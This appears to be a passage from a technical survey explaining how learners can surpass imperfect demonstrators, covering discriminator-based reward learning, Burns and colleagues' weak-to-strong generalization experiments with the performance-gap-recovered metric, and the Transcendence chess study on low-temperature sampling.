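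Sun and van der Schaar also describe a way to learn a reward from the same answers. A classifier D learns to tell the demonstrator's answers from the model's own, and the reward for an answer is

r(y|x) = log D(y|x) − log(1 − D(y|x)),

where D(y|x) is the classifier's probability that the demonstrator wrote it. The language model trains on this reward, the classifier trains on the model's new answers, and the cycle repeats. GAIL and AIRL imitate robots in much the same way.

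The two approaches minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Fine-tuning penalises the model for giving a low probability to anything the demonstrator wrote, so the model learns to spread its probability across all her answers, including the bad ones. The classifier's reward penalises the model for writing what she rarely writes, so a model that can't match her completely may concentrate on her most typical answers. A model flexible enough to match her exactly learns the same distribution under either approach, including all her mistakes.

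This second method can still train a learner to outperform the demonstrator if training stops before the model matches her. With an ideal classifier, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability of giving that answer to the current model's. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and we compute this reward once, against the starting model, then always choose the answer with the higher reward. This example and its numbers are the author's own.

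| Demonstrator is right | Starting model is right | Reward for the right answer minus reward for the wrong one | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.85 | Right every time |
| 40% | 20% | 0.98 | Right every time |
| 40% | 60% | −0.81 | Wrong every time |

The demonstrator in the middle row is usually wrong, but she is right more often than the starting model, so the reward favours the right answer. As in D-REX, the useful information is the contrast between her behaviour and something worse. The last row shows that optimising the frozen reward magnifies her habits where they are worse than the starting model's. If the classifier keeps training alongside the model, the reward shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more like the demonstrator, and in all three rows the model ends at her level.

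Written answers alone do not indicate which row applies to a question. In their fine-tuning experiment, Kim and colleagues supplied some of the missing information by specifying how far each demonstrator could fall short.

### A strong model with a weak judge

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a large model judged answers for smaller ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse by training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to judge work they can't fully evaluate.

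They used models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. A weak model learned from half of the comparisons and then predicted the preferences in the other half. A stronger model trained on these predictions. To see what it could have achieved, the experimenters also trained a strong model on the human labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered,

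(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak model's accuracy).

For example, if the weak model reaches 65% and the ceiling is 75%, a student that reaches 66% has recovered 10% of the gap.

That is roughly what happened with reward models. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

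More weak labels did not solve the problem. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the human labels often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the student learning the weak model's errors. They expect that with unlimited data, the student would copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. Stopping training at the best point raised the share recovered by about five percentage points, but finding that point required the human labels.

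First training the student on the text of all the answers, without any preferences, raised the share by 10 to 20 points. With ideal stopping as well, the share reached 30% to 40%. These results may overstate what a weak supervisor can achieve, because some of the answers came from people or stronger models, and the student could learn directly from the quality of those answers.

In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues separated the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their type. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The weak classifier, which served as the supervisor, used only some of the features. The student used more, so it could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes.

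| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The weak classifier's own mistakes | Hardly better than its supervisor |
| Random flips, with the same overall accuracy | Much more accurate than its labels |
| The weak classifier's mistakes plus random flips | Close to the weak classifier without the flips |

In the last row, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. The rule for flipped labels would give the first two datasets the same value because they have the same number of wrong labels.

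These results are from 2023, and later work uses harder tests. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the idea when the data change between the two stages. Its weak reward model only picks the better of two new answers, which discards information about which judgements were close, whereas the 2023 study passed on the weak model's probabilities. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains a weak supervisor, a strong student and a strong ceiling model in each domain and evaluates the reward models under a shift in preferences. A student can recover much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on familiar comparisons by learning what one group of people likes, but this may not help with another group.

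Burns and colleagues warn that their setting may be too easy in one respect. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, perhaps because language models are not trained to predict the mistakes of smaller models. But they are trained on a lot of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to copy.

### Outplaying the players in the data

A model can sometimes surpass its demonstrators without learning a reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (50 million parameters) to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The models had no access to a board or the rules. Each model trained only on games between players below a certain rating, then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels.

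The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves according to the probabilities it has learned, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one.

| Highest rating in the training games | Result at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Rated about 1500, well above every player in the data |
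| 1300 | Rated about 1500, above every player in the data |
| 1500 | Did not surpass the best players in the data |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player in its data. At a temperature of 1, a model that fits its data perfectly plays each move like a randomly chosen player, so its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards and can't exceed the best player's. At a lower temperature, the model chooses moves by something like a majority vote among the players.

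The vote can be right even if most of the players are wrong. Suppose a position has ten possible moves, and one of five players knows the best one while the others choose at random (illustrative numbers). The best move then has a probability of 28% and each of the others 8%, so at a low temperature the model almost always picks the best move. If a different player is the expert in each kind of position, the model outplays all five. This resembles Kim and colleagues' demonstrators, who each knew one portal, but here no one has to state the limits of what each player knows.

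Lowering the temperature makes a shared mistake more frequent. If 55% of the players fall for a trap and 30% see the right move, a model trained on their games plays the right move 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost never at a temperature near 0. More games from the same players wouldn't help, because the trap would still be the most likely move. Lowering the temperature works better when players make different mistakes, since the probability is then spread over many wrong moves and none is as likely as the right one.

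Lowering the 1000-rated model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, and in some the chance of winning rose by more than 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players usually make reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

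Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-rated model failed because stronger players' mistakes vary less. They found that the moves played in common positions were less varied in the datasets with higher rating limits. But this measure covers all moves, not just mistakes, so it also falls when players agree on a good move. The two successful models reached about the same level from quite different data, which could mean that the model's size, or playing without a board, limited all of them to about 1500. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how much the players' mistakes overlap while keeping their ratings the same.
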